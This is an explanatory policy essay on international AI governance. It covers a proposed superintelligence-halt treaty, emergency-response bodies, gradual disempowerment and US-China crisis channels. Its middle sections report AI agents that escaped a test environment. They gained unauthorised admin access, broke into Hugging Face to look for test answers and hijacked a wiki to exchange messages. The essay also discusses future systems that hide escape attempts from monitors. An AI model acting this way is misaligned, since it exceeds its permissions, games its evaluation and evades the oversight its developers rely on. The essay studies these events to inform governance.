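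Another reason for doubt, according to *International AI Institutions*, is that governments increasingly prefer to extend existing bodies or sign non-binding agreements, a change that people who propose new treaties often underestimate. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues, however, that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world, and that countries' dependence on one chip supply chain creates leverage. That leverage may not last, because China is building its own chip industry. MIRI also expects that a crisis or near miss could prompt rapid action.

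Under the MIRI draft, the Executive Council can order an inspection only by consensus, so even if both countries joined, the United States could block an inspection of an American company that China suspected. To address this, the draft allows both countries to keep monitoring each other with their own intelligence services and to act alone if they find credible evidence. This protects each from the other's veto, but it leaves few steps between suspicion and sanctions or force.

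The timetable is also tight. The accused state has five days to explain itself and another day to admit inspectors. A government that openly broke the treaty and seized a monitored data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the cap, in about 12 days. If a run of that size were enough to build a dangerous system, that would leave about six days to make every other decision and stop the run. Scher and colleagues note that destroying the world's AI chips and the capacity to make them might extend the time needed to build such a system to a decade or more, but they judged that the loss of useful AI would be too great.

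### The power to forbid

Critics fear that a body strong enough to stop everyone else could become a tyranny. The danger is greatest with MAGIC, which could end up owning the only superintelligence. Sharing the system's benefits with member states would not give them control over it. Under the MIRI draft, nobody owns such a system, but two governments hold vetoes over all the others, and states gain new powers to track researchers.

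Scher and colleagues reply that the present course concentrates power more, because if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed the company, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. This is a good argument for preferring the draft to an unregulated race, but a weaker one for preferring it to ordinary regulation, if regulation could also prevent such a monopoly.

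*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes a central organisation that would control computing resources, but every participating country would also be able to monitor and halt dangerous development anywhere. No single government could then take over the system unopposed. However, a country could halt a laboratory for commercial or political reasons, so the scheme would need a trusted way to settle false accusations.

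### Enforcement that starts a war

One article in the MIRI draft lets a state attack a site if it has credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence there. Possible measures include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The attacker must try sanctions and diplomacy first unless time is short, limit harm to civilians, publish its reasons, and stop when the threat ends. Other members promise not to retaliate.

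Scher and colleagues argue that frightened governments would attack even without agreed rules, and that clear rules make such attacks rarer and more limited. They point to Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2010, and to the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and a strike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could lead to a much larger war. A country outside the treaty would also not have promised to hold back. The council would review each attack afterwards, but the United States or China could veto a finding against itself. Barnett and Scher earlier rated a coordinated halt as having a low risk of war. That rating therefore depends on the threat of force deterring violations without an attack.

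### What a halt would cost

A halt would delay any benefits of more capable general AI, perhaps for decades. Scher and colleagues also expect losses for industry and financial markets, and the United States would give up its lead in AI. People would still have today's models and could continue to develop specialised systems for medicine, science and industry.

The size of the loss depends on how much specialised systems can do without better general ones, and on how long the halt lasts. A model that predicts protein shapes may still speed up drug research, but a system that could run a whole laboratory might be forbidden. Scher and colleagues would lift the halt after alignment research had succeeded for years and experts agreed on the methods, which could take far longer than Plan A's delay to about 2040. People who think a takeover is very unlikely can reasonably reject a halt of decades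 and still accept a delay of a few years.

### The other scenarios, and a treaty that nobody breaks

The grades below assume that governments adopt the MIRI draft and fund it properly.

| Scenario | Grade |
|---|---|
| Misuse | Helps under conditions: attackers must need better models than those already public |
| Accident | Does not address: the draft has no reliability rules for permitted systems |
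| Sudden takeover | Helps under conditions: dangerous training must still need many chips, and existing models must be unable to automate AI research |
| Gradual loss of control | Helps under conditions: the loss must depend on more capable models than those in use when the halt begins |
| Conflict among AI actors | Helps under conditions: the powers must accept checks on military computing, and enforcement must not itself start a war |

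Gradual loss of control could happen even if every state obeyed the treaty. Inspectors could confirm at every visit that the chips were running only the old models the treaty allows, while governments, banks and political parties handed more and more decisions to those models.

The halt would still slow this process. Companies could not keep replacing people with more capable general models each year, and citizens would have time to choose which decisions people should keep making. How much the halt helped would depend on when it began, because models already in use would stay in use. A treaty signed in 2023 would have left people with systems like GPT-4, while one signed now would leave them with far more capable ones.

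Scher and colleagues suggest that leaders might also require progress on unemployment and concentrated power before ending the halt, but their draft assigns no one to work on either. If governments ended the halt only because researchers had learned to align superintelligence, people would have even more reason to hand decisions over to it, and the competition that pushes them to do so would resume.

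## Emergency response

Even under a strict prohibition, governments need a plan for a system that is already causing harm, because inspectors can miss a project and a permitted system can turn out to be dangerous. Emergency response means warning people who could be harmed or could help, coordinating the response by deciding who does what and getting many organisations to act at the same time, and halting the system, for example by switching it off or ordering its operator to do so.

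In the earlier example, several countries let the same AI product run their electricity grids. The response to the first failure would include warning the other operators to check their controllers, coordinating the supply of generators to the hospitals that needed them most, and halting use of the product everywhere. Anyone with the facts and the operators' contact details can give a warning, but a coordinator needs other organisations to follow its lead. Halting the product requires legal authority over the operators or technical access to the system, and governments seldom give an international body either.

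### Who would hold the power to act

The legal scholar Simon Chesterman proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency modelled on the IAEA, and *International AI Institutions* summarises its emergency functions. The agency would collect and share information about uncontrolled AI systems, notify governments early of emergencies, and develop the forensic skill to identify who was responsible for a "rogue" system. Governments would do most of the work of stopping such systems. A board of governors would oversee the agency continuously, rather than leaving oversight to an annual conference. The agency's authority would come from member states, and its enforcement would escalate in steps.

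Gutierrez proposed a secretariat that could issue "red notices" about dangerous AI systems, named after the alerts the police organisation Interpol circulates about wanted people. Each country decides for itself how to respond to an Interpol notice. Gutierrez also proposed an arbitration board where developers and governments could contest a notice. This would protect companies from false alarms, but because hearings take time, a notice would have to stand while the board considered the complaint.

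The Global Foresight Observatory, proposed by Pauwels, would be a platform on which governments and other organisations prepare together for the effects of new technologies. It might help governments recognise a danger, but it would have no power over anyone, and its work would end before an emergency began.

The political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board whose main job would be coordination. It would work through national regulators and international standards bodies to keep relations between states stable as AI changes, so its power would depend mostly on what the regulators could already do at home. Bremmer and Suleyman also suggested that the board might govern open-source AI and block uploads of very dangerous models. This would let it halt the spread of a model, but not stop copies that people had already downloaded.

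A few authors would let an international body halt AI systems. Chowdhury proposed a body, funded unconditionally by AI companies, that could order them to change or stop using a generative AI system. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy wanted a watchdog with the legal authority to intercept and halt unlawful attempts to build AGI. Nindler would back an enforcement agency with force in extreme cases, if authorised by the UN Security Council, where the United States and China hold vetoes.

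More recent designs leave the halting to states. Under MIRI's 2025 draft treaty, member states would carry out any sanctions or attacks themselves, and the treaty would authorize them. The UN advisers did not say who would control the "off-switches" they described in 2023. In September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, which the two governments could use to warn each other.

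The European Union has gone furthest in practice. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to demand documents, evaluate frontier models, request access to them and fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, according to The Next Web. These powers rest on EU law and do not depend on a company's consent. The unit had 36 staff when it gained them.

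### The breach of Hugging Face

An incident in the summer of 2026 shows how these jobs were done without an international emergency body. OpenAI was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it did not plan to release, could exploit software flaws. AI agents running on these models left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

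| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the internet without permission. |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to agents misusing an internal service. The on-call team advises that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have gained administrator control of the service and takes it offline. Testing resumes two days later. |
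| 8 July | Agents again begin to reach the internet. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | A new alert prompts OpenAI to investigate its own agents. |
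| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two events, tells Hugging Face and begins containment. |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model. |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version from the same family of models. |

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the intrusion and removed the intruder itself, reported the matter to law enforcement, and advised its users to replace their access credentials. Its investigators first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. The investigators then finished the analysis in hours with a downloadable model on their own computers. An international forensic team would need a similar tool ready before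 an emergency, or it could lose its first day to the same problem.

Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that OpenAI had no legal duty in the United States to disclose the breach. California and New York require companies to report an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. Arnold and Llerena (2026) call for better rules on sharing such information in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*.

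Bastians and Herbosch (2026) report in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI also informed the EU's AI Office. They consider this incident reportable under EU law but warn that future ones may not be. Providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents without undue delay, but the law exempts research and testing before release. MLex (2026) reported that lawmakers and lawyers were unsure how the exemption applies once a model escapes from a test.

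As far as public accounts show, international bodies recorded and assessed the breach but did not help to stop it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an online monitor of AI incidents. On 20 July, its entry *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) described an attack by an unidentified agent. The next day, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) named the source. The summaries are AI-generated and carry a notice that they are not the OECD's official views. They are useful to researchers but told news readers nothing new.

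The AI Office asked for more information after judging the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Its requests also covered an incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen made the requests public in mid-October, twelve weeks after OpenAI's announcement. Twelve weeks may be reasonable for a regulator enforcing a law but is far too slow for an emergency team.

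A body like Chesterman's agency might have helped if companies had told it about smaller events. On 26 May, OpenAI's agents used six exposed Hugging Face access tokens to create a repository and a small web application on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July breach. Even so, a report could have warned Hugging Face, 46 days before the breach, that AI agents were using its customers' tokens. For that to happen, someone at OpenAI would have had to notice the tokens as well as the internet access.

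The agency would have gained less by acting later. If it had received evidence from both companies on 16 July and linked the two cases at once, it would have saved only four days, and the intrusion at Hugging Face had already ended on the 13th. The agency's forensic work would matter more if a developer hid its model's involvement, because Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the attack until OpenAI came forward.

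### The UN panel's account

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its brief on the breach on 21 September. The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. This definition can apply even if the system neither seeks power nor causes a catastrophe.

Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a misaligned goal, was able to pursue that goal, and was in surroundings that let it do so. In the summer of 2026, a real system met all three conditions. These conditions closely match those for a takeover in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio also chairs.

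The three conditions can be present without a full loss of control. From 8 to 20 July, nobody at OpenAI was steering the agents or knew that they had reached another company's systems. Once staff understood what was happening, they stopped the tests within about a day. The agents depended on models that OpenAI was running, so OpenAI could still switch them off. The breach therefore showed that people may fail to notice that they need to stop a system even when they are still able to stop it.

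The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also limits its conclusions in its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The brief separates what happened in the incident from what more capable agents might do later. It does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat uncertainty as evidence that the systems will stay controllable. The page introducing the brief adds that the panel estimates neither the probability nor the timing of such an event. The panel offers practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options without recommending any of them. The published text is an unedited advance version.

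Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel's treatment of the breach as a technical failure of alignment distracts from the company's poor oversight and from ordinary corporate liability. The panel did say the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, but it considered misaligned goals the graver concern. For emergency planning, a regulator who can fine companies may be enough if careless companies are the main danger. But if training also produces agents that hide what they are doing, a careful company could have the same emergency, and someone would need a way to detect and stop its system.

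The panel made its strongest case for an international role in warning, because AI failures can cross borders and no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern. The panel also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, the principle on which the Security Council acts. The Council held a meeting on AI two days after the brief appeared, and Bengio attended.

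The brief came 62 days after OpenAI's public announcement. The panel drew on an independent investigation that METR published about 36 days after the announcement. Two months is fast for an international scientific body, and a careful one probably needs that long. But a brief that arrives that late can only help people prepare for the next incident.

### Whether help could arrive in time

Maas and Villalobos object that governments may be "far too slow" to stop a misaligned system already in use, and this objection would apply even to a well-designed emergency body.

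The best reply is that a dangerous system, or an earlier one like it, will probably cause smaller failures first, so governments need not wait for a takeover before they act. The events of 2026 support this. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in May, June and early July. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while, and Anthropic disclosed in April that its Mythos model had gained unauthorised access during internal use. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the policy research institute IAPS, calls the breach a clear warning shot and expects more significant incidents.

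Small failures help only if the people who see them tell others. Staff at OpenAI saw no need to stop the test on 27 June, and the company resumed testing on 7 July after a more serious compromise. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The American reporting thresholds add to the problem by excluding the small failures that would leave time to act. *The Loss of Control Playbook* and similar guides for policymakers can describe a danger's early stages, but governments still need to be told when those stages occur. As of July 2025 only China and the EU had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

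Even compulsory reports can arrive late. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki to exchange messages. OpenAI sent the European Commission an incident report about the takeover, but the Commission would not say when it arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

A more basic weakness in the reply is that future systems may not fail visibly. Training that punishes clumsy escape attempts could produce a system that tries to escape only when it is likely to succeed. Christiano's worry that engineers will remove the warnings by fixing every small failure also applies. The breach is good evidence that today's systems give warning, but weaker evidence that systems able to plan around their monitors will.

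The reply therefore answers the objection if governments prepare in advance, but not if they begin to respond only after an escape. Governments that take small failures seriously can agree on contacts, rehearse a shutdown and give someone the power to decide. If they have done none of this before a capable system escapes, those earlier warnings will not make the response faster.

### How fast a takeover each job could meet

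The July incident gives a real figure for the first stage of a response. OpenAI took 12 days to notice the agents' activity, trace it and begin containment. The earlier example of an international body allowed 14 days for its board to vote and 30 for a government to enforce the decision:

12 + 14 + 30 = 56 days

An eight-week response would come two weeks too late for a takeover that takes six weeks. If a duty officer could decide within a day and the government could act within five, the total would fall to 18 days. Most of the remaining delay would be detection, which an international body can shorten only if companies let it monitor their systems or quickly report what they see.

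The table assumes that the takeover begins with a visible sign. If the system hides its preparations, the time available to respond is shorter than the full takeover.

| Time from first sign to irreversible harm | Warning | Coordinating | Halting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | Only through automatic alerts that already connect companies and governments | Too late | Only by automatic controls or staff on duty at the operator |
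| Days | In time if the first company to notice tells others the same day | Only among teams that have already rehearsed together | By the operator, while the system still runs on its computers |
| Weeks | In time if companies report promptly | In time if a standing body can decide within a few days | In time if the governments where copies are running can quickly order a shutdown |
| Months | In time | In time, even through ordinary diplomacy, if the leading powers agree | Possible until the copies are too many or too well hidden |

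Speed is only part of the difficulty. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) ranks cases by how severe the harm is and how hard people would find it to interrupt. The July agents were easy to interrupt once OpenAI had found them, so a second authority able to shut them down would have added little. An international body's power to halt a system becomes valuable when the operator refuses to act, or when the system has copied itself to computers in other countries. In those cases, the body would also most need the consent of a government that might be protecting the operator.

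Emergency response helps against a sudden takeover only under certain conditions. Warning is the easiest job to give an international body, because it requires reports and trust but no power over anyone's computers. Coordination could work for a takeover lasting weeks or months if governments had chosen the decision-makers beforehand. If the takeover lasted only hours or a few days, the operator's own staff and automatic controls would have to halt it.

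## Gradual loss of control and conflict among AI actors

Emergency teams start work when somebody reports an event, such as the breach of Hugging Face. A gradual loss of control may never produce such an event, and two automated defence systems could fight a war before anyone reported it. In both scenarios, institutions would have to do most of their work in advance.

### Why economies and governments serve people

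*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives two reasons why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also cannot function without people, a less visible reason to which the paper gives more weight.

Companies have to pay the workers they need, and workers spend their wages, so companies make what workers want. Consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the American economy, and pay for work has made up about 60 per cent for over a century. If AI systems did most of the work, this link between companies and workers would weaken even if no law changed.

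Suppose a country produces 100 units of goods and services a year and pays 60 of them to its workers. AI then triples output to 300. If the workers' share falls to 25 per cent, they receive 75 units, so they are richer than before but have a smaller share of output. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. If the share falls to 10 per cent, workers receive 30 units, half of what they had. In the worst case, absolute disempowerment, AI companies outbid people for land and energy, and many people cannot afford necessities even though the country looks rich.

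Governments need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare the future they fear with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can more easily ignore their citizens because they do not need their taxes. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would be similar. It would also employ fewer officials who could question an order or apply a harsh rule leniently.

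Culture has also depended on people. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them, which limits the harm it can do. If AI systems wrote, spread and selected most of what people read and watched, such an ideology could keep spreading after it had ruined its human followers.

### Why inspectors would find no violation

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that involves many agents and has no defining event. Much of the work of managing it would therefore come late, when people bring AI into workplaces and need other sources of income. Labour and welfare ministries do this kind of work, and an international AI body would have no authority over them.

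The most familiar statistics could also be reassuring for years. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. A minister who watched only wages would see them reach a record high shortly before the collapse.

Inspections could be falsely reassuring. Kulveit and colleagues point out that each AI system could do what its owner asked while society drifted away from what people want. An inspector could pass a bank's loan system, a ministry's drafting system and a newspaper's writing system without detecting that drift.

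The governments that run international bodies would be changing in the same way. Each would have a reason to accept these changes, for fear of falling behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the most powerful economies could end up in the states whose people have the least power. These states would probably also have the most influence over any international AI body.

### Measuring influence and keeping delegation reversible

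Gradual loss of control suggests three functions for an international institution: measuring how much influence people still have, keeping delegation to AI reversible, and getting countries to agree on limits that none of them can gain by abandoning.

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for the economy, culture and government. Statisticians could calculate AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital, and count the major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems. They could compare how much widely consumed content people and AI systems produce. They could also track AI's role in courts, policymaking and the security forces, and use the complexity of new laws as a rough sign of whether citizens can still understand them.

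An international body could agree on common definitions of AI influence, as governments do for national income, so that ministers could compare countries. It is hard to tell whether an AI system is helping people decide or deciding for them. If a doctor accepts an AI system's advice in 98 of 100 cases, the advice may be excellent or the doctor may have stopped checking. Researchers could test this in a simulation by including some wrong advice and counting how often the doctor rejects it. Nobody yet knows how much influence AI can have before people can no longer recover control, so at first the body could report a trend but not a safe limit.

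Delegation is reversible in practice only if:

time to restore human control < time people can do without the system

For example, a pensions office might dismiss its caseworkers and let an AI system handle every claim. Nine years later, hiring and training replacements would take 18 months, but pensioners could manage without payment for perhaps one month. No minister would dare switch the system off, even if the law allowed it at any time. If the office had kept a few hundred caseworkers processing some claims by hand every week, it could probably take over urgent payments in time.

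Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* includes a story in which nobody keeps a way to reverse the shift to automated companies. The companies trade mainly with one another and supply people with cheap goods. In one version, they stop using ordinary money, so auditors have no payment records to follow. Because prices are low, competition lawyers cannot show that consumers are suffering. In another version, some people ask officials to shut the companies down, but officials cannot do so without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

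Countries need to agree on limits because a country that limits AI alone puts itself at a disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI systems' ownership of assets, and taxing AI revenue to support people and keep them involved in important sectors. They expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps, because the more profit a rule prevents, the more companies gain by evading it. As with safety standards, an international agreement would stop companies from escaping the rules by moving to another member country, but they could still move to a country outside the agreement.

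Published proposals contain only parts of these functions. According to *International AI Institutions*, the Global AI Observatory that Mulgan and others proposed would have working groups on AI's effects in critical areas and publish an annual report on the state of AI. Bak-Coleman and others would have their panel study how information technology affects social, economic and political systems. Either body could collect the indicators, but neither would be responsible for measuring human influence or have the power to preserve it. Ho and colleagues' eight functions and the UN advisers' 2023 list do not include reversible delegation. Kulveit and colleagues call for international coordination without designing a body for it, and write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

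If governments adopted all three functions, the grade for gradual loss of control would rise to "helps under conditions". The main condition is that governments accept slower growth to guard against a danger that most voters may not notice.

### Reasons to doubt the gradual scenario

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues and of Kasirzadeh, who describes smaller harms that accumulate until a triggering event causes collapse. It argues that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped while companies still needed people for most work, people would keep much of their leverage. However, the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues requires only steady improvement, not a sudden leap, and AI has so far kept improving.

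History also gives reason for doubt. Earlier machines replaced weavers and clerks, but workers found other jobs, and the share of American income paid for work stayed roughly the same. Kulveit and colleagues reply that those machines automated narrow tasks, while AI may compete with people at nearly every kind of thinking. The stable share is weak evidence about AI's effects because earlier machines left people something better to do and AI might not.

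A more specific objection to Critch's story is that a company's AI system can serve its shareholders faithfully, be as automated and efficient as its competitors, and still spend the profits as the shareholders wish. The story therefore needs an explanation of why faithful systems would let their owners starve. This objection makes extinction look less likely than Critch's ending suggests, but it does not help people who own no shares. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's argument that even owners may lose power during rapid growth, as English landowners did to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution.

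Voters could also intervene during relative disempowerment, when they would still have incomes and elections, by demanding that judges, teachers and ministers remain human. Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies can use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Yet many governments did eventually restrict tobacco, after a great many people had died. The comparison is therefore better evidence that companies could delay voters' demands for a long time than that they could defeat them permanently, though a delay would have the same effect if it lasted until the change was irreversible.

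Redistribution would solve the income problem but might leave citizens with even less power over their government. If they lived on its payments and it no longer needed their taxes, officials could threaten to cut those payments, and citizens would have little to withhold in return.

### How automated rivals could escalate

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* compares processes that continue no matter who carries out the steps to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Different people can lead at different times without changing where the group ends up. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to keep one member away.

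Critch's war between two automated retaliation systems works similarly. An engineer could replace one country's system with a better product, but the new system would still face a rival set to retaliate. Each government also has a reason to make its system faster, because the slower side might lose its weapons before it could use them. Critch draws on sociologist Charles Perrow's work on "tightly coupled" systems, in which a failure in one part quickly spreads to others. Engineers often respond to the problems of tight coupling by coupling systems more tightly. For example, if one country lets its interceptor drones fire without approval, its neighbour may remove a 30-second approval step from its own defences to keep up.

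Speed then makes diplomacy difficult. Suppose that each side's system needs five seconds to detect a move and answer it:

5 seconds + 5 seconds = 10 seconds for one exchange, or 6 exchanges a minute

If it takes ten minutes to connect the two defence ministers by telephone, the systems will have completed 60 exchanges before either minister speaks.

Agreeing to check reported attacks before responding could reduce the risk of accidental war more than better detectors. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of two countries has a warning system with a one in 1,000 chance each year of reporting an attack that never happened, and that either report starts a war. Over 50 years, the chance of war is about 9.5 per cent. Detectors with half as many false alarms would reduce it to about 4.9 per cent. If both countries instead kept the original detectors but agreed to wait for a check that caught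 nine out of ten false alarms, the chance would fall to about 1 per cent. However, a country that waited during a genuine attack might lose some of its weapons, so neither government would want to adopt the pause alone.

Companies could clash in the same way on a smaller scale. For example, two banks might use AI agents to defend their networks. One agent mistakes a burst of ordinary payments for an attack and blocks the other bank, whose agent responds by blocking the first bank. Agents at other banks then cut their own connections, and shops across the region cannot take cards.

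### Crisis channels, limits, rules for agents and a way to stop

A crisis channel works best in the minutes or days before a clash. If a country's drones drift towards a foreign ship because of a software fault, an officer can call to explain. But an attacker would also claim a fault, so the foreign officer needs a reason to believe the caller. The two militaries could agree beforehand on what counts as evidence, such as turning the drones around within one minute.

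Governments could limit the military use of AI by forbidding systems to launch nuclear weapons or begin a major attack without a human decision. This limit would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot tell by looking at a drone whether it needs human approval to attack, and its owner can change the software overnight. The limit may still influence how officers train and what equipment they buy, but a frightened rival might not rely on it.

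Rules could require AI agents to identify their owners, avoid threats, limit how quickly they escalate, and ask a person before answering an attack with a larger one. Critch calls for more cooperative and less competitive ways of interacting, and for evidence that would convince the parties of this. In the banking example, the cards would have kept working if a rule had let agents slow another bank's payments but required human approval to block them.

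Ending a clash requires a stop signal that both sides' systems obey, that an enemy cannot easily fake, and that a malfunction is unlikely to trigger. Each side must also see that the other has stopped, because a system that stops alone may lose. Engineers could test the signal in joint exercises. The UN advisers' "off-switches" might serve this purpose if rival militaries accepted them.

Some proposals for military AI rely on confidence-building measures, steps that rivals take to reassure each other without giving up their weapons. The defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested several in 2021, including an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement. They modelled it on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for their navies' encounters and agreed to meet regularly to discuss problems. The new agreement would cover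 autonomous vehicles, especially at sea and in the air. It would reduce the risk that one side mistakes a machine's behaviour for something its commander intended, and would give the two militaries a way to consult.

This is the closest of these proposals to a set of rules for how AI agents deal with one another. It suits ships and aircraft, which officers can observe, better than cyberattacks, where the victim may not know whose agent is responsible. Hugging Face, for example, did not know for several days. The agreement would also be of little use once a war had begun, since rules for avoiding misunderstandings do not restrain a government that wants to fight.

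United Nations plans leave most of this work to others. The UN AI Advisory Body wanted global governance to avert "AI arms races", but its proposed AI office would focus on civilian uses, and it suggested involving the Office for Disarmament Affairs on military systems. The neutral coalition that Ho and colleagues described might reduce the pressure to race, but it would not give two commanders a way to communicate during a crisis.

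### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The United States and China, the two governments whose consent matters most, have begun to set up crisis channels. In May, after Donald Trump visited China, a Chinese spokesman said the leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September produced written commitments. The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

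| Date in 2026 | Subject | Form |
|---|---|---|
| September | A dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a session due in November | Written statements by both governments |
| September | A channel for AI incidents | Written statements by both governments |
| September | A memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries | China's written statement, as a document still to be signed |
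| November | Basic guardrails for AI | Trump's remarks, without details |
| November | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | An American official's spoken account |

The September texts from the White House and China's State Council differ on AI mainly in what they call it. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the State Council wrote "AI" in both places. Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the American wording does not limit the channel to systems far more capable than people.

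Neither government's description of the channel defines an incident or identifies who would answer a call. China's one-page statement was "light on details", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, nevertheless saw the planned contacts between officials and militaries as an effort to make stability less dependent on the two leaders. Less dependence on the leaders is an advantage because a duty officer can answer a call at any hour without waiting for a summit.

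The November understanding addresses a more dangerous problem but is weaker in form. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it in a television interview on 20 November. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that people should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". These are different rules, since a drone that shot down one aircraft on its own would break the first but perhaps not the second.

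Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement. Catherine Thorbecke reported in December that, in China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". That wording covers more than weapons but commits neither country to a particular procedure. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026).

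Even a written rule requiring human involvement would not prevent the war that Critch describes, because in one version people order the retaliation themselves. Human involvement prevents a war only if the officer has time to doubt the system, information from another source and permission to do nothing. An agreement that both countries will wait for confirmation from a separate sensor would address the danger more directly. It would also be easier to rehearse than a promise of human involvement, although neither side could fully verify that the other was keeping it.

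Crisis channels, agreed limits, rules for agents and a stop signal would together help against conflict among AI actors, but only if the rivals set them up in peacetime and keep using them when relations worsen. So far the United States and China have announced crisis channels and described a version of agreed limits. Neither government's published statements on their talks mention rules for agents or a stop signal.

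### When a member of the body causes the harm

In both scenarios, the party causing the harm may belong to the institution meant to stop it. A government that depends on taxes from automated companies would vote on whether to limit them. A government whose defence systems had started a clash would have a seat, and perhaps a veto, on the council that judged the clash. Institutions designed to help their members against terrorists or an escaped AI system can assume that members want the help, which may not be true in these scenarios.

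The same difficulty arises if a government or company uses obedient AI to seize power. Rulers have always needed soldiers and police, who can refuse orders or let a government fall. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI could replace enough of them to remove this check, and help rulers predict and suppress protests. If a company's leaders took over a country this way, they could claim its seat in the international body and appoint the official who receives the inspectors' reports.

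Some rules would reduce the problem. A member could lose its vote in cases about itself. The body could accept evidence from whistleblowers, foreign researchers and other members' intelligence services, so that an accused government could not end an investigation by refusing to answer. Members could also agree in advance on penalties that take effect unless a majority stops them, as in the trade scheme that Trager and colleagues proposed.

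These rules work best against a country that depends on the others. A small state that loses access to AI chips has a strong reason to reverse course. But the United States and China have most of the world's computing power for AI, and either could ignore a vote it lost. Governments accept such rules most readily when nobody knows whom they will bind, and both powers can already guess whom these would bind.
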